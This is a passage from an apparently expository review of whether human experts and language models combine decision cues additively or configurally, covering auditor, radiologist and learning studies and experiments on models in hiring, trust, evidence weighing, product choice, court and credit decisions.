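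Scatter had a small effect on the psychologists' ratings and no detectable effect on their accuracy. Accounting for it raised the share of variance explained in the ratings by about one percentage point, from a base near 58 percent. Experts' ratings correlated with the hospital diagnosis at 0.285 and trainees' at 0.281. It is still unclear whether scattered profiles indicate psychosis, because the test on the diagnoses had less than a 10 percent chance of detecting the effect.

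### An audit task that called for an interaction

Early studies of auditors gave results similar to those for radiologists. Brown and Solomon take as typical a 1974 experiment by Ashton in which auditors rated companies' internal controls. Fewer than 9 percent of the possible two-way interactions were significant. All the interactions together explained an average of 6.4 percent of the variance, and some of that was presumably noise.

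Brown and Solomon objected that nobody had given a reason to expect interactions in that task, and they designed a task in which sound auditing requires an interaction. An auditor who wants to know whether the customer debts on a company's books exist can ask the customers to confirm them, or can check the sales records and watch for the payments. If either check finds no problems, the other adds little, so the auditor's estimate of the risk should fall sharply after the first check and only slightly after the second.

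Ninety-five auditors from one firm, each with three to four years' experience, rated the risk of error on a 100-point scale for 16 checklists of completed and uncompleted procedures. For 79 of the auditors (83 percent), at least one interaction explained more than 4 percent of the variance in ratings, a threshold Brown and Solomon had set from a pilot study. That figure alone is weak evidence of configural cue use, because each auditor rated each checklist only once, which left no estimate of noise, and any of ten interactions could cross the threshold. If an auditor combined the cues additively and noise made up 15 percent of the variance in their ratings, the chance that at least one interaction would cross the threshold is about 37 percent.

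The predicted interaction between the two substitute checks is much stronger evidence. It crossed the threshold for 46 auditors, nearly twice as many as the next most common interaction, and had the predicted shape for 45 of them. Among the 46, it explained an average of 12.7 percent of the variance, about double what all interactions together explained in Ashton's study.

| Study | Judges | Separate cues | Interactions |
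|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer | 9 radiologists | most of the variance | about 10% |
| Slovic | Broker A | 72% | 7% |
| Slovic | Broker B | 80% | 5% |
| Ashton | auditors rating internal controls | not given here | 6.4% |
| Brown and Solomon | the 79 auditors with an interaction above the threshold | 75.8% | 15.8% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the broker figures include only significant effects, the radiologist and internal-control figures are totals across all interactions, and the last row leaves out the 16 auditors without a large interaction.

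Brown and Solomon also measured how much predicted risk changed when the interaction was left out of the model. The average change was 8.8 points. For the 20 percent of auditors with the largest changes, the predicted risk when both checks were complete was 18.2 points with the interaction and 2.5 without it. Someone who planned an audit from the simpler model would think the accounts much safer than these auditors did. The share of variance explained by the interaction did not reliably indicate the size of the change. For one auditor, the interaction explained 6.4 percent of the variance and changed the predictions by 11.5 points, while for another it explained 18.1 percent and changed them by 1.6.

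In Schepanski's 1983 study of creditworthiness judgments, analysis of variance favoured the linear model, but removing the configural terms made the prediction errors substantially larger.

### Learning a configural relation from feedback

Auditors and psychologists bring years of training to a task, so it is hard to know where the interactions in their judgments come from. In the laboratory, a researcher can create a configural relation and watch people learn it. Edgell, Harbison and colleagues, in *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, had 181 students diagnose one of two strains of flu from three symptoms, shown on a screen as the colour, shape and size of a figure. The students saw the correct answer after each of 400 trials.

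For one group of students, the only symptoms that mattered were colour and size. When the figure was one size, red indicated one strain and blue another, each with 90 percent probability, but when it was the other size, colour was useless. A second group had the same arrangement with shape in place of colour. For a third group, colour was informative with one size and shape with the other. In all three groups, the interaction was exactly as informative as the single cue.

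Edgell and colleagues expressed the students' final choices as average weights for each cue and each interaction. The table shows those weights as percentage-point changes in the students' choices when the colour or shape changed.

| What the students had to learn | Effect when the cue was informative | Effect when it was useless |
|---|---|---|
| Size shows when to use colour | 50 | 34 |
| Size shows when to use shape | 36 | 8 |
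| Size shows whether to use colour or shape | 54 | 10 |
| Perfect match to the flu rates | 80 | 0 |

All three groups learned something configural, but each gave the interaction less weight than the single cue. Students in the colour group kept responding to colour when it was uninformative. The students who had to choose between colour and shape gave more weight to interactions than the other groups did, although their task was the most complicated. Edgell and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that in real situations one fact often shows which others to consult, as when one symptom leads a doctor to ask about another. The first two groups differed only because of the choice of colour or shape, which is a reason for caution.

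Earlier experiments in the same tradition found that people used configural information less as the task became more complex. They also used it more when the cues formed a single object than when the cues were separate. Both findings are relevant to the professional studies, where the cues were often items on a long list.

In one model that accounts for the main findings, a learner attends to either a single cue or a pattern of cues on each trial, and switches between them from trial to trial. If this is right, a modest interaction in someone's averaged judgments may come from a mix of trials on which they used only a pattern of cues and trials on which they used colour alone.

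### Were interactions rare in the judges or in the tasks?

Brown and Solomon's study offers some of the best evidence that the task matters, because the same auditors could look additive in one task and configural in another a short time later. Of their 95 auditors, 46 had just completed a different experiment, on internal controls, which had classed them as nonconfigural. The other 49 were new. In the second task, 79 of the 95 had at least one large interaction, so at least 30 of the 46 must have had one. Noise could account for some of those 30, but probably not for most of them.

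Researchers had also mostly chosen tasks that gave judges little opportunity to use cues configurally. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 158 of the 208 laboratory environments had only two or three cues, and in most of the 208 the cues were uncorrelated. Finding no interactions in judgments based on a few unrelated numbers is weak evidence about how a doctor reads a patient's file.

The tests also contributed. Hoffman wrote in 1968 that an undirected search for configural relationships in a finite set of data was "virtually doomed to disappointment". A researcher who uses knowledge of the field to predict a particular interaction can test only that one. Such predictions led to the findings about substitute audit checks and the psychologists' extra weight on pathology.

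Still, the sceptics were right about more than their critics allow. Meehl's task used real patients rather than a few unrelated, artificial cues, and clinicians expected strong interactions, but the one that Ganzach found explained about 1 percent of the variance and did not measurably improve accuracy. Even in the audit task built to require an interaction, the separate effects of the cues explained most of the variance. Experts claim that they constantly reinterpret each fact in light of the others, but their judgments show far less interaction than that. The evidence fits a mostly additive policy, with strong interactions in a few places where training, feedback or the logic of the task gives a reason for them.

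### When the diagnosis changes the cues

All of these analyses treat the cues as fixed inputs. In the gastric ulcer study they were fixed, because the researchers supplied the signs. But a radiologist at work has to find the signs on the film first, and an opinion about the diagnosis may influence what the radiologist sees.

Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, tested this with chest films of young children, half of whom had bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways. In the first experiment, three leading paediatric radiologists read 50 films twice, a week apart, and marked whether each of five features was present. They had no case history and didn't have to give a diagnosis. In 16 of the 150 pairs of readings, a radiologist changed the answer on all five features. If the features were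 independent, all five changes should have gone in the same direction in about one of those 16 pairs, but they did so in 14. The radiologists seem to have formed an overall impression of each film and judged the doubtful features to fit it.

In Norman and colleagues' second experiment, four experts read the films with a short history attached. For the 26 ambiguous films, half the readings came with a history of fever, cough and rapid breathing, and the other half with a note that the child was well and having a routine check before surgery. The history of illness raised the rated likelihood of bronchiolitis, which is reasonable, but it also led the experts to report about half a feature more per film. On ambiguous films of healthy children, they reported each feature 28 percent of the time with the history of illness and 14 percent of the time without it. On films of children who had bronchiolitis,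 the history made almost no difference. The overall effect on features was weaker (p = 0.09) when the analysis excluded features the experts had marked as uncertain.

Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, describes a related study in which radiologists read the same images with different descriptions attached. They raised more false alarms in the part of the lung the description drew attention to and fewer elsewhere, but their accuracy for whole cases did not change.

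Norman and colleagues point out that using context to interpret an X-ray can be good practice. A heart can look enlarged because the patient was turned to one side, so a careful reader uses the context to decide whether the enlargement is real.

Policy capturing can miss the effect of context on how judges interpret what they see. Suppose a researcher asks radiologists to list the features they see on a film, then regresses their diagnoses on those features and the patient's history. The history has already influenced the list, so part of its effect will be included in the weights on the features. An additive model may then fit well even if the history changed how the radiologists interpreted every shadow on the film. Supplying the features instead, as the gastric ulcer study did, prevents this reinterpretation. To detect it, a researcher has to vary the context while keeping the film the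 same.

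## Experiments that vary the cues given to language models

Slovic's stockbrokers each rated 128 companies, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 pairings of a freelancer with a project, three times each. With that many judgments, a researcher can detect interactions far too small to have shown up in the studies of people, but only if the regression includes them. Two of the largest experiments on language models relied mainly on regressions that omit most interactions. Experiments that tested for interactions directly found some large ones, which differed between models.

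### Close fits from additive regressions

Hoffmann and colleagues built 10,800 profiles of web developers by combining the values of ten attributes, including skills, years of experience, daily rate, education and reputation on the freelancing platform. Each profile's first name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The values they list would give 21,600 combinations, so either the experiment used half of them or the list contains an error. They paired every profile with each of 16 project briefs, which varied the size of the client's company, the recruiter's gender, whether the work was on site and whether it was full time. Gemini read each pair in French and gave the chance of a hire a score out of ten.

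A weighted sum explained 90 percent of the variance in the scores. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can pick up interactions nobody has specified, explained 93 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that Gemini's scoring was "largely additive in practice". When they repeated the experiment with writers of search-engine content, the weighted sum explained 86.5 percent.

The gap of three percentage points can't be read as the share of the variance due to interactions, because the regression already includes an interaction among its variables. It describes each pair by the freelancer's attributes and by how well the freelancer matches the brief. One of the match variables marks freelancers who want to work remotely when the brief requires them on site, a mismatch that lowered their scores by about 0.5 points. That penalty depends on the freelancer's preference and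 the client's requirement together, so it is an interaction, but the regression treats it as a single cue and counts it towards the 90 percent. The effect is small. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so a penalty of 0.5 in one of four equally common combinations produces an interaction worth about 0.9 percent of the variance.

Both models leave out other interactions. The published equation for the main regression has no terms for the brief's own attributes, such as company size, and the forest used the same inputs, so it couldn't learn that company size changes the effect of experience. A separate regression showed that Gemini penalised inexperience more when the client was a large company. Interactions of this kind fall within the 7 percent that the forest missed. Hoffmann and colleagues also calculated both percentages on the pairs they had used for fitting, which favours the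 forest because it is more flexible. The three-point gap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the interactions in Gemini's scores.

The regressions that let each weight vary by demographic group are a more direct test. Besides the differences for Arabic names, Gemini's penalty for charging below the client's budget was larger for women than for men, and its penalty for charging above the budget was smaller. A freelancer with a bachelor's degree scored about 0.10 points lower than one with a master's if both were otherwise ideal, but lost 0.066 points less for inexperience and 0.043 less for wanting remote work on an on-site project. The estimates are mixed, although Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that penalties are more severe for minority candidates who also have weaker signals, such as a partial skill match. The penalty for a serious skill mismatch, for example, was 0.019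 points smaller for freelancers with Arabic names.

Effects of this size barely affect the overall fit. About a third of the profiles had Arabic names and a third had too little experience, so a difference of 0.071 points in the penalty for inexperience accounts for roughly 0.015 percent of the variance. A regression could reach an R² of 0.99 without capturing this difference. The near-additive fit and the group differences are both real, but an employer who wants to know whether Gemini applies one standard to everyone needs to know the group differences.

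Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, also used a factorial design. They wrote 144 descriptions of a person, crossing high and low competence, benevolence and integrity with two genders, three ages and three religions. GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and several versions of Gemini made five kinds of decision about these people, such as how much to lend a friend who is starting a business or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. There were 12 runs for each description, and 43,200 in total. About 1,000 people answered the same questions about a subset of the descriptions.

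Lerman and Dover fitted only the separate effect of each cue, choosing linear regression for simplicity and for comparison with earlier research on trust. With their design, they could also have tested every interaction and used the 12 runs to estimate the noise. The adjusted R² ranged from 0.063, for GPT-4o mini's donations to a nonprofit's founder, to 0.838, for GPT-5's babysitting hours. For people, it ranged from 0.004 to 0.615. As with a low R_s, the low values could reflect noise, curved effects, interactions or, in this case, a few very large sums of money.

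Another difficulty is that their predictors were correlated. They used the ratings of competence, benevolence and integrity that each model gave at the end of the same conversation. In the loan scenario, GPT-5's ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.48. The regression shows GPT-5 lending $1,905 less for each extra point of benevolence, even though benevolence and loan size had a weak positive correlation. GPT-5 may penalise kindness in borrowers, or the integrity rating may have absorbed part of the effect of the kind description. Regressing the loans on the high and low descriptions, which were uncorrelated by design, would have avoided this ambiguity.

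Hebrew University's announcement of this research, *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), compares the models' scoring of the three traits to "separate columns in a spreadsheet". The comparison rests on the models' trait ratings being less correlated with one another than people's were, which doesn't show that the traits had additive effects on the models' judgments. A model could rate a babysitter's honesty and competence independently and still decide against leaving a child with anyone who lacked either.

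### Conflicting reports

The benchmark in *What Counts as Evidence?* includes a direct test of interactions. In a typical scenario, a binder is in the upper cabinet at 10:00 according to a trusted record, but in the lower cabinet at 12:00 according to two later messages. The model has to choose which location the evidence better supports at 14:00. There is no correct answer, so the researchers measured how often the model chose the location given in the later messages and how that rate changed with the cues.

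The experiment crossed three cues, each with two values, to produce eight versions of each scenario. The sources behind the messages had been right in either seven or four of eight earlier cases. The evidence identified the binder either completely or only in part. The two messages came either from two separate original records or from one shared record. Thirteen models answered all eight versions of each scenario, and the main results come from the 300 most tightly matched of the 500 scenarios.

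The largest interactions were between source history and independence. The table shows how many percentage points a good history added to the share of choices that followed the messages. The interaction is the difference between the two conditional effects, which are equally far from the average.

| Model | Average effect of a good history | With separate records | With a shared record | Interaction (95% interval) |
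|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 48.7 | 62.1 | 35.4 | 26.7 (20.3 to 32.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.7 | 4.9 | 42.6 | −37.7 (−43.3 to −32.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 7.2 (2.0 to 12.2) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.3 | 99.2 | 89.5 | 9.7 (7.2 to 12.2) |

Grok and Claude both used the two cues configurally, but in opposite ways. For Grok, separate records added 32 points when the sources had good histories and 5 when they had poor ones. For Claude, separate records added 36 points with good histories and 74 with poor ones. Grok's pattern fits probability theory better. A source that is right half the time about two possible locations provides no information, so adding a second one doesn't help. Independence should therefore matter only when the sources are better than chance.

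Some of Claude's interaction may be a ceiling effect. The published effects imply that Claude sided with the messages at least 79 percent of the time when the histories were good and the records separate, so the second advantage had less room to raise that share. A different scale could remove Grok's interaction or Claude's, since a good history raised the share in both columns. But on the scale of actual choices, Claude's average effect of 23.7 points is far from both of its conditional effects.

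The benchmark's table contains 44 interaction estimates whose intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so about two would exclude zero by chance alone. GPT-5.4's interaction of 7.2 could be one of them. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the two largest interactions, Grok's and Claude's, because their intervals are so far from zero.

### A pilot result that did not replicate

The researchers had originally been interested in a different interaction, between the quality of the evidence and its independence, which appeared strong in a pilot with 50 scenarios. They specified a test of it in advance and ran the test on six Qwen models with the 300 matched scenarios. One model gave too few valid answers to analyse. In the other five, the estimated interaction ranged from −1.3 to 3.0 percentage points, and every corrected p-value was 1.0.

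They also compared regressions with and without interactions on held-out scenarios, using log loss, a measure of prediction error that is largest for confident mistakes. Adding the interactions changed log loss by less than 0.0013 for every language model. For these models and cues, an additive regression predicted new choices about as well as a configural one.

That result shows less than it seems to, because several of the Qwen models hardly responded to the cues. None of the three cues changed Qwen3.8-27B's choices by as much as one percentage point on average. A model that gives nearly the same answer to all eight versions can't show a large interaction, whatever rule it follows. Qwen3.5-9B did respond to quality and independence, by about 13 points each, but the regression predicting its choices had a log loss of 0.664 with or without interactions, only slightly better than the 0.693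 from predicting 50 percent every time. The additive regression therefore explained little of the variation in its choices, most of which must have come from other differences between the scenarios.

The held-out comparison also left out Grok, Claude and the GPT models, where the interactions were largest. Claude showed the interaction that had failed to replicate in Qwen. Complete identification raised the share following the messages by 16 points when the messages shared a record and by 1 point when they came from separate records. GPT-6 Sol had a smaller interaction of the same kind, with increases of 9 points for a shared record and about half a point for separate records. The failed replication is good evidence against a quality-independence interaction common to all language models, but it is no evidence that a particular model lacks one.

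### When one cue decides every case

In the factorial test, source history alone changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 percentage points, which left little room for interactions between cues. In a separate test, two sources with unequal histories disagreed, and the researchers swapped the histories while keeping everything else the same. GPT-6 Sol switched to siding with the other source in all 300 matched scenarios.

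Source history determined nearly every choice in the factorial test, and the average effect of independence was only 0.7 points. That average combines two opposite effects, about 6 points with good histories and −4 with poor ones. In another layout, which compared two people passing on one shared record with two people passing on separate records, separate records raised the share by 42.3 points, so GPT-6 Sol can clearly use information about independence. The results most likely differ because source history had already determined the choice in the factorial test, much as the most important cue does under a lexicographic rule.

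The weight on independence also differed greatly between the layouts for Qwen3.5-27B (8.7 and 58.7 points), and it differed in the opposite direction for Claude (55.0 and 27.0). Only GPT-5.4 had similar weights in both (70.2 and 75.0). For most models, a cue's weight in one layout is therefore a poor guide to its weight in another.

The benchmark also tested whether the effect of the messages' position in the prompt depends on the time they describe. The messages described either 12:00, later than the trusted record, or 08:00, earlier than it, and they appeared either before or after the record in the text. For GPT-5.4, putting the messages first reduced the share of cases in which it followed them by 26.0 points when they described 12:00 but by only 1.7 points when they described 08:00, an interaction of −24.3 points. This is probably partly a floor effect, because GPT-5.4 followed the 08:00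 messages in at most about 20 percent of cases and the share couldn't fall much further.

Qwen3.5-9B's interaction, −20.3, was almost the same size as GPT-5.4's but reflected a different error. Putting the messages first made Qwen more likely to follow them, by 31.0 points when they were outdated and 10.7 points when they were current. Its error was to accept outdated information because it came early, whereas GPT-5.4's was to discount current information that came early.

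### Context that changes a cue's weight

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether context only shifts a choice or also changes how much other cues matter. Its predictions come from a theory of human choice in which people first decide what kind of purchase they are making, then attend more to quality if it feels like a treat and more to price if it feels practical.

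In Sun and colleagues' benchmark of about 140,000 trials, a model chose between a standard and a premium version of the same product, such as two chef's knives. Before the choice, a shopper made a statement suggesting either a treat or a practical purchase. For example, the shopper had just earned a small reward, or was buying the knife for no special reason. There were five kinds of statement, each with a treat and a practical version. Sun and colleagues then raised the premium price in ten steps, up to double, and separately varied the described quality.

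For each series, they fitted this equation to the log-odds of choosing the premium version:

log-odds = β_H × Treat + β_R × log r + β_HR × Treat × log r + controls

The variable Treat is 1 for a treat and 0 for a practical purchase. In the price series, r is the factor that multiplies the premium price, and in the quality series it is the ratio of the two quality scores. β_H is the additive shift, and β_HR is the interaction. The theory predicts a positive β_HR in both series, because a treat should weaken the negative effect of price and strengthen the positive effect of quality.

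The additive shift was large. All 12 models chose the premium version more often when the purchase sounded like a treat, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. The interactions were much less consistent. Token probabilities aren't available for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the test covered the other ten models and the five kinds of statement, or 50 combinations. Both interactions had the predicted sign in 26 percent of these combinations and the opposite sign in 12 percent.

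If the signs were random, about a quarter of the combinations would match the theory on both counts, so 26 percent hardly supports it. But Sun and colleagues describe the sensitivities as tightly estimated, and the sensitivities varied by model and statement, so the interactions weren't just noise. The kind of shop page the customer was browsing changed both weights in the predicted direction in six of the ten models, but the reason for shopping, such as replacing a worn-out knife, did so in none.

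In the remaining 62 percent of combinations, the treat version made a model either more sensitive to both price and quality or less sensitive to both. A simpler interpretation of these results is that the model became more or less decisive without changing the balance between price and quality, since multiplying all of its log-odds by a single number would have the same effect. Some of these models may still fit the theory. If a treat increased both weights but increased the weight on quality more, the balance would shift towards quality as predicted, but the combination would fail the test.

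Another result is harder to reconcile with a purely additive shift. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred one version before the shopper added a statement. Across the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, the statement changed the log-odds most when that preference was weak. Because the measure is log-odds, the limits of the probability scale can't explain this, so the effect of the statement depended on the products.

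In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) studied a task in which one cue should determine whether another matters. They asked models to rate conditional statements such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The TV will probably work whatever Mark is wearing, so the probability is high, but people find the statement odd because the socks are irrelevant. A judge who uses relevance configurally should respond more to probability when the first half of the statement is relevant to the second.

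Orth and colleagues used 144 statements in 12 everyday contexts. The first half supported the second in a third of the statements, counted against it in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest. Small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 rated each statement five times from 0 to 100. With plain prompts, relevance changed the effect of probability in every model except the larger Llama. In the larger Qwen, a 10-point increase in probability raised the rating by about 2 points when the first half was irrelevant and by about 6 when it supported or counted against the second. For people, the effect of probability also depended on relevance, and was strongest when the first half supported the second.

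This evidence is a little weaker than a test with manipulated cues, because the probability in the regression was the model's own estimate from a separate prompt. If those estimates were less accurate for irrelevant statements, the effect of probability would look weaker for those statements even if the model used no configural rule. The estimates agreed well across repeated runs, but a model can repeat an inaccurate estimate.

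The larger Llama stopped being additive when the prompt included three worked examples, and the effect of probability became clearly stronger for relevant statements than for irrelevant ones. Orth and colleagues chose the examples at random and suspect that they made the models more sensitive to statements whose first half counts against the second. Whether a model appears configural can therefore depend on the examples in its prompt.

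*What Counts as Evidence?* reports a larger change of this kind. With the original text, exchanging the histories of two disagreeing sources changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 1.0 percentage point. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made no further difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence, which favoured neither answer, raised it to 64.4 points. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point in every condition, although the rule did make the model more responsive to independence.

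### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Judgment | Output | Models | Test for interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Fit between freelancer and project | Rating out of 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Demographic groups and brief attributes, but not all pairs of cues |
| Lerman and Dover | Trust in a person | Ratings, money, days or hours | Five OpenAI and Google models | None |
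| *What Counts as Evidence?* | Which of two accounts to believe | Choice | 13, including GPT-6 Sol | All combinations of three cues |
| Sun and colleagues | Standard or premium product | Choice and log-odds | 12, including GPT 5.4 | Context with price, and context with quality |
| Orth and colleagues | Acceptability of a statement | Rating out of 100 | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, from 2024 | Relevance with probability |

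The largest interactions appeared where one cue affects how much another should count. For example, a second report adds more if it is independent, and a probability matters more if the two halves of a statement are connected. A freelancer's attributes are more like separate merits, and their interactions with demographic groups were tiny. Studies of auditors found a similar contrast, with strong interactions in the task that logically required them.

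The comparison is suggestive at best, because the studies also differ in their models and outputs. The hiring result comes from a single model, and none of the other four studies gave that model or its successors the hiring task. An average rating out of ten can also show a change of a few hundredths of a point, which may be too small to change a choice. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank three freelancers instead of rating each one, skills became by far the most important attribute, experience and reputation lost weight, and gender and ethnicity gained some. Because each weight is a share of the total, part of that gain may only reflect the fall in other weights.

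Newer models aren't consistently more or less configural than older ones. The clearest comparison within one company is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, which took the same test. Exchanging source histories changed GPT-5.4's choices by 6.3 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 100, while the average effect of independence in the factorial test was 70.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol. The three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, from successive versions, hardly responded to the exchange (0.7, 4.0 and 0.0 points). A lender who has captured the policy of one version has little reason to assume that the next will weigh the cues the same way, even if both recognise equally well which source has the better record.

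Averaging across occupations can also obscure differences between them. Female names made almost no difference to Gemini's ratings of web developers but lowered its ratings of content writers. An audit of developers alone would have missed this penalty, and pooling the two occupations would have understated it for writers.

Lerman and Dover's loan results leave a similar question open. GPT-5 lent men about $5,400 more than women on average, but the gap could be the same for every borrower, or concentrated among competent borrowers, who received larger loans, or among those whose competence was in doubt. These patterns would call for different remedies, and the regression with only separate effects can't distinguish them. The experiment's data could distinguish them, since there are about 430 GPT-5 loans for each combination of gender and described competence.

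## Language model decisions on real cases and texts

Researchers write the cases for a factorial experiment, but when they use existing texts such as court judgments or chatbot answers, they can only choose which cues to record and must accept how those cues are correlated. The results apply to the kind of case a model will be given in practice. However, the cue weights are less certain than in an experiment, and interactions are much harder to detect.

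### Correlated and missing cues

Consider a version of the invented loan judge with only two cues, coded +1 and −1 as before:

score = 50 + 10 × income + 15 × history + 5 × income × history + noise

The noise is the same as before. In an experiment with 40 applicants, ten have each combination of income and history. Among real borrowers, people with high incomes tend to have good histories. Suppose that of 40 real borrowers, 19 have both, 19 have neither, one has only a high income and one has only a good history. The cues then correlate at 0.9.

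| | Ten applicants of each kind | Cues correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the income coefficient (true value 10) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Standard error of the interaction coefficient (true value 5) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Noise-free variance that a weighted sum explains | 92.9% | 99.2% |

The judge uses the same rule in both columns, but when the cues are correlated, the weighted sum fits the judge's decisions almost perfectly because so few applicants have exactly one strength.

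The two mixed applicants are also the only evidence of how the judge weighs the cues against each other. If an odd phrase raises the score of the applicant with a high income and a bad history by 10 points, the coefficients in a linear regression change from 10 and 15 to 12.5 each, and income looks as important as history. In the balanced experiment, the same error would change each coefficient by only 0.25.

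When cues have many values, correlation between them also makes a curved effect of one cue look like an interaction between two. If two normally distributed cues correlate at 0.9, their product correlates at 0.95 with the square of either cue. A judge who only gives extra points for extreme incomes may then appear to combine income with history.

Missing cues also distort the weights. A researcher who never records history would estimate the income coefficient at 23.5 instead of 10, because income and history are correlated and the income coefficient would include part of history's effect.

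Correlations of 0.9 occur in judgments of text. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined language models that score answers on several criteria and found correlations above 0.93 for most criteria. When two cues correlate at 0.93, standard errors are 2.7 times as large as when they are uncorrelated.

### Ten models and the European Court of Human Rights

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. Weller and Barkett used 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on this article, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues in nine families, such as delay and access to counsel. Ten language models then received a structured profile of each case and decided it themselves.

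Weller and Barkett fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and one to each language model's, using the same cues and a ridge penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the estimates more stable when cues overlap, but it tends to spread weight across overlapping cues even if the judge uses only one of them.

To compare a model's weights (b) with the court's (c), they calculated the cosine similarity:

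cosine = Σ bᵢcᵢ / (√Σ bᵢ² × √Σ cᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 when one set of weights is a positive multiple of the other and −1 when it is a negative multiple. Weights of 10 and 15 have a cosine of 0.92 with weights of 15 and 10. If the cues are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the cosine equals the matching index G. If the cues are correlated, the two can differ greatly, and a low cosine can exaggerate how differently two judges decide. For example, a judge who uses only income and a judge who uses only history have a cosine of zero, but if income and history correlate at 0.9, so do the judges' scores.

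The cosines with the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano, the only negative value, to 0.84. GPT-5.4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 were all above 0.82, while Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to zero. Neither price nor general benchmark scores explained the ranking. Models with higher cosines agreed with the court more often (correlation of 0.85 across 30 combinations of model and prompt).

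In one of those prompts, Weller and Barkett told the models which cues had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. The cosine rose from −0.21 to about 0.70 for GPT-5.4-nano and from −0.06 to about 0.63 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models that already matched the court most closely had little room to improve. In another prompt, Weller and Barkett described how the model's own weights had differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. Claude's cosine rose about as much as with the first prompt, but Grok's fell from 0.84 to about 0.50.

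The coding is a possible weakness. GPT-5.4-mini coded the cases and was also the model closest to the court. It may have interpreted the cue labels the same way in both tasks, which would give it an advantage over models that interpret them differently. Grok did almost as well without coding any cases, so the advantage is probably small. More fundamentally, errors in the coding affect every set of weights, and Weller and Barkett report no comparison with human coders. The judges in Strasbourg also had whole case files, so some of what influenced them may not be among the 45 cues.

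### Credit decisions and protected attributes

Weller and Barkett repeated the comparison with five of the models and the German credit data. They treated the dataset's "good" and "bad" labels as a bank's past decisions. But according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data, the label records whether the borrower complied with the contract. The left side of the lens is therefore repayment, so the comparison shows whether the models weighted the facts according to how they relate to repayment, not whether the models shared a bank's policy.

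According to the corrected release, the loans date from 1973–1975, and the older version, which Weller and Barkett cite, has severe errors in the descriptions of its codes. If the prompts relied on those descriptions, they contained false statements about some applicants.

That might help explain why the models did so badly. The cosines ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. On 600 cases split evenly between good and bad, the models' accuracy was between 44 and 54 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for a regression fitted to the labels. Telling the models the historical weights raised every cosine, but none above 0.21. When Weller and Barkett told Grok that it approved fewer applicants than the historical 70 percent, the share it called good risks rose from 37.5 to 99.5 percent. The 70 percent figure was itself misleading, because whoever assembled the data had heavily oversampled bad loans.

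The models reproduced some of the historical weights but not others. Weller and Barkett measured each cue's share of the total weight, averaged here over the five models.

| Cue | Before learning the historical weights | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Loan duration | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Credit amount | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Personal status and sex | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Foreign-worker status | 0.11 | 0.05 |

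In the historical labels, personal status and sex had a share of 0.16 and foreign-worker status 0.13. The models moved towards the historical weights on ordinary financial facts, but not on these two protected attributes. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models resist using them, though they can't tell whether this comes from training against discrimination or from a general difficulty adopting someone else's policy.

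The share for foreign-worker status fell partly because one cue's share can grow only if others shrink. That is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the share Claude gave it dropped from 0.15 to 0.03 while the average share for personal status and sex hardly changed. The result for sex is harder to interpret because the dataset gives single men and non-single women the same code, so the historical weight can't show how sex was related to repayment.

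The models' descriptions of their weighting also differed from the fitted weights. Claude labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8 percent of cases. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because a fitted weight reflects differences between applicants, and a cue that is the same for most applicants can explain few of them even if the model uses it every time.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) found a more direct contradiction. All three of its models stated that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but one model's estimated cue effects were positive at high ratios.

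### What a high AUC can hide

Weller and Barkett's credit study also shows how closely a weighted sum can reproduce a language model's decisions. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the regression gives a higher score to a randomly chosen applicant the model approved than to a randomly chosen one it rejected, with ties counting as half. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

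On held-out cases, a weighted sum of the cues predicted the five models' decisions with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the historical repayment labels. This is evidence that the models' decisions depended mostly on the cues taken separately. If the models had mainly followed an exclusive-or rule, the AUC would have been close to 0.5.

However, the gap between the models and the historical labels is weak evidence about additivity. Repayment depends on illness, job losses and other events that no loan file contains, so any regression would predict repayment less well than it predicts the decisions of a model that reads only the file.

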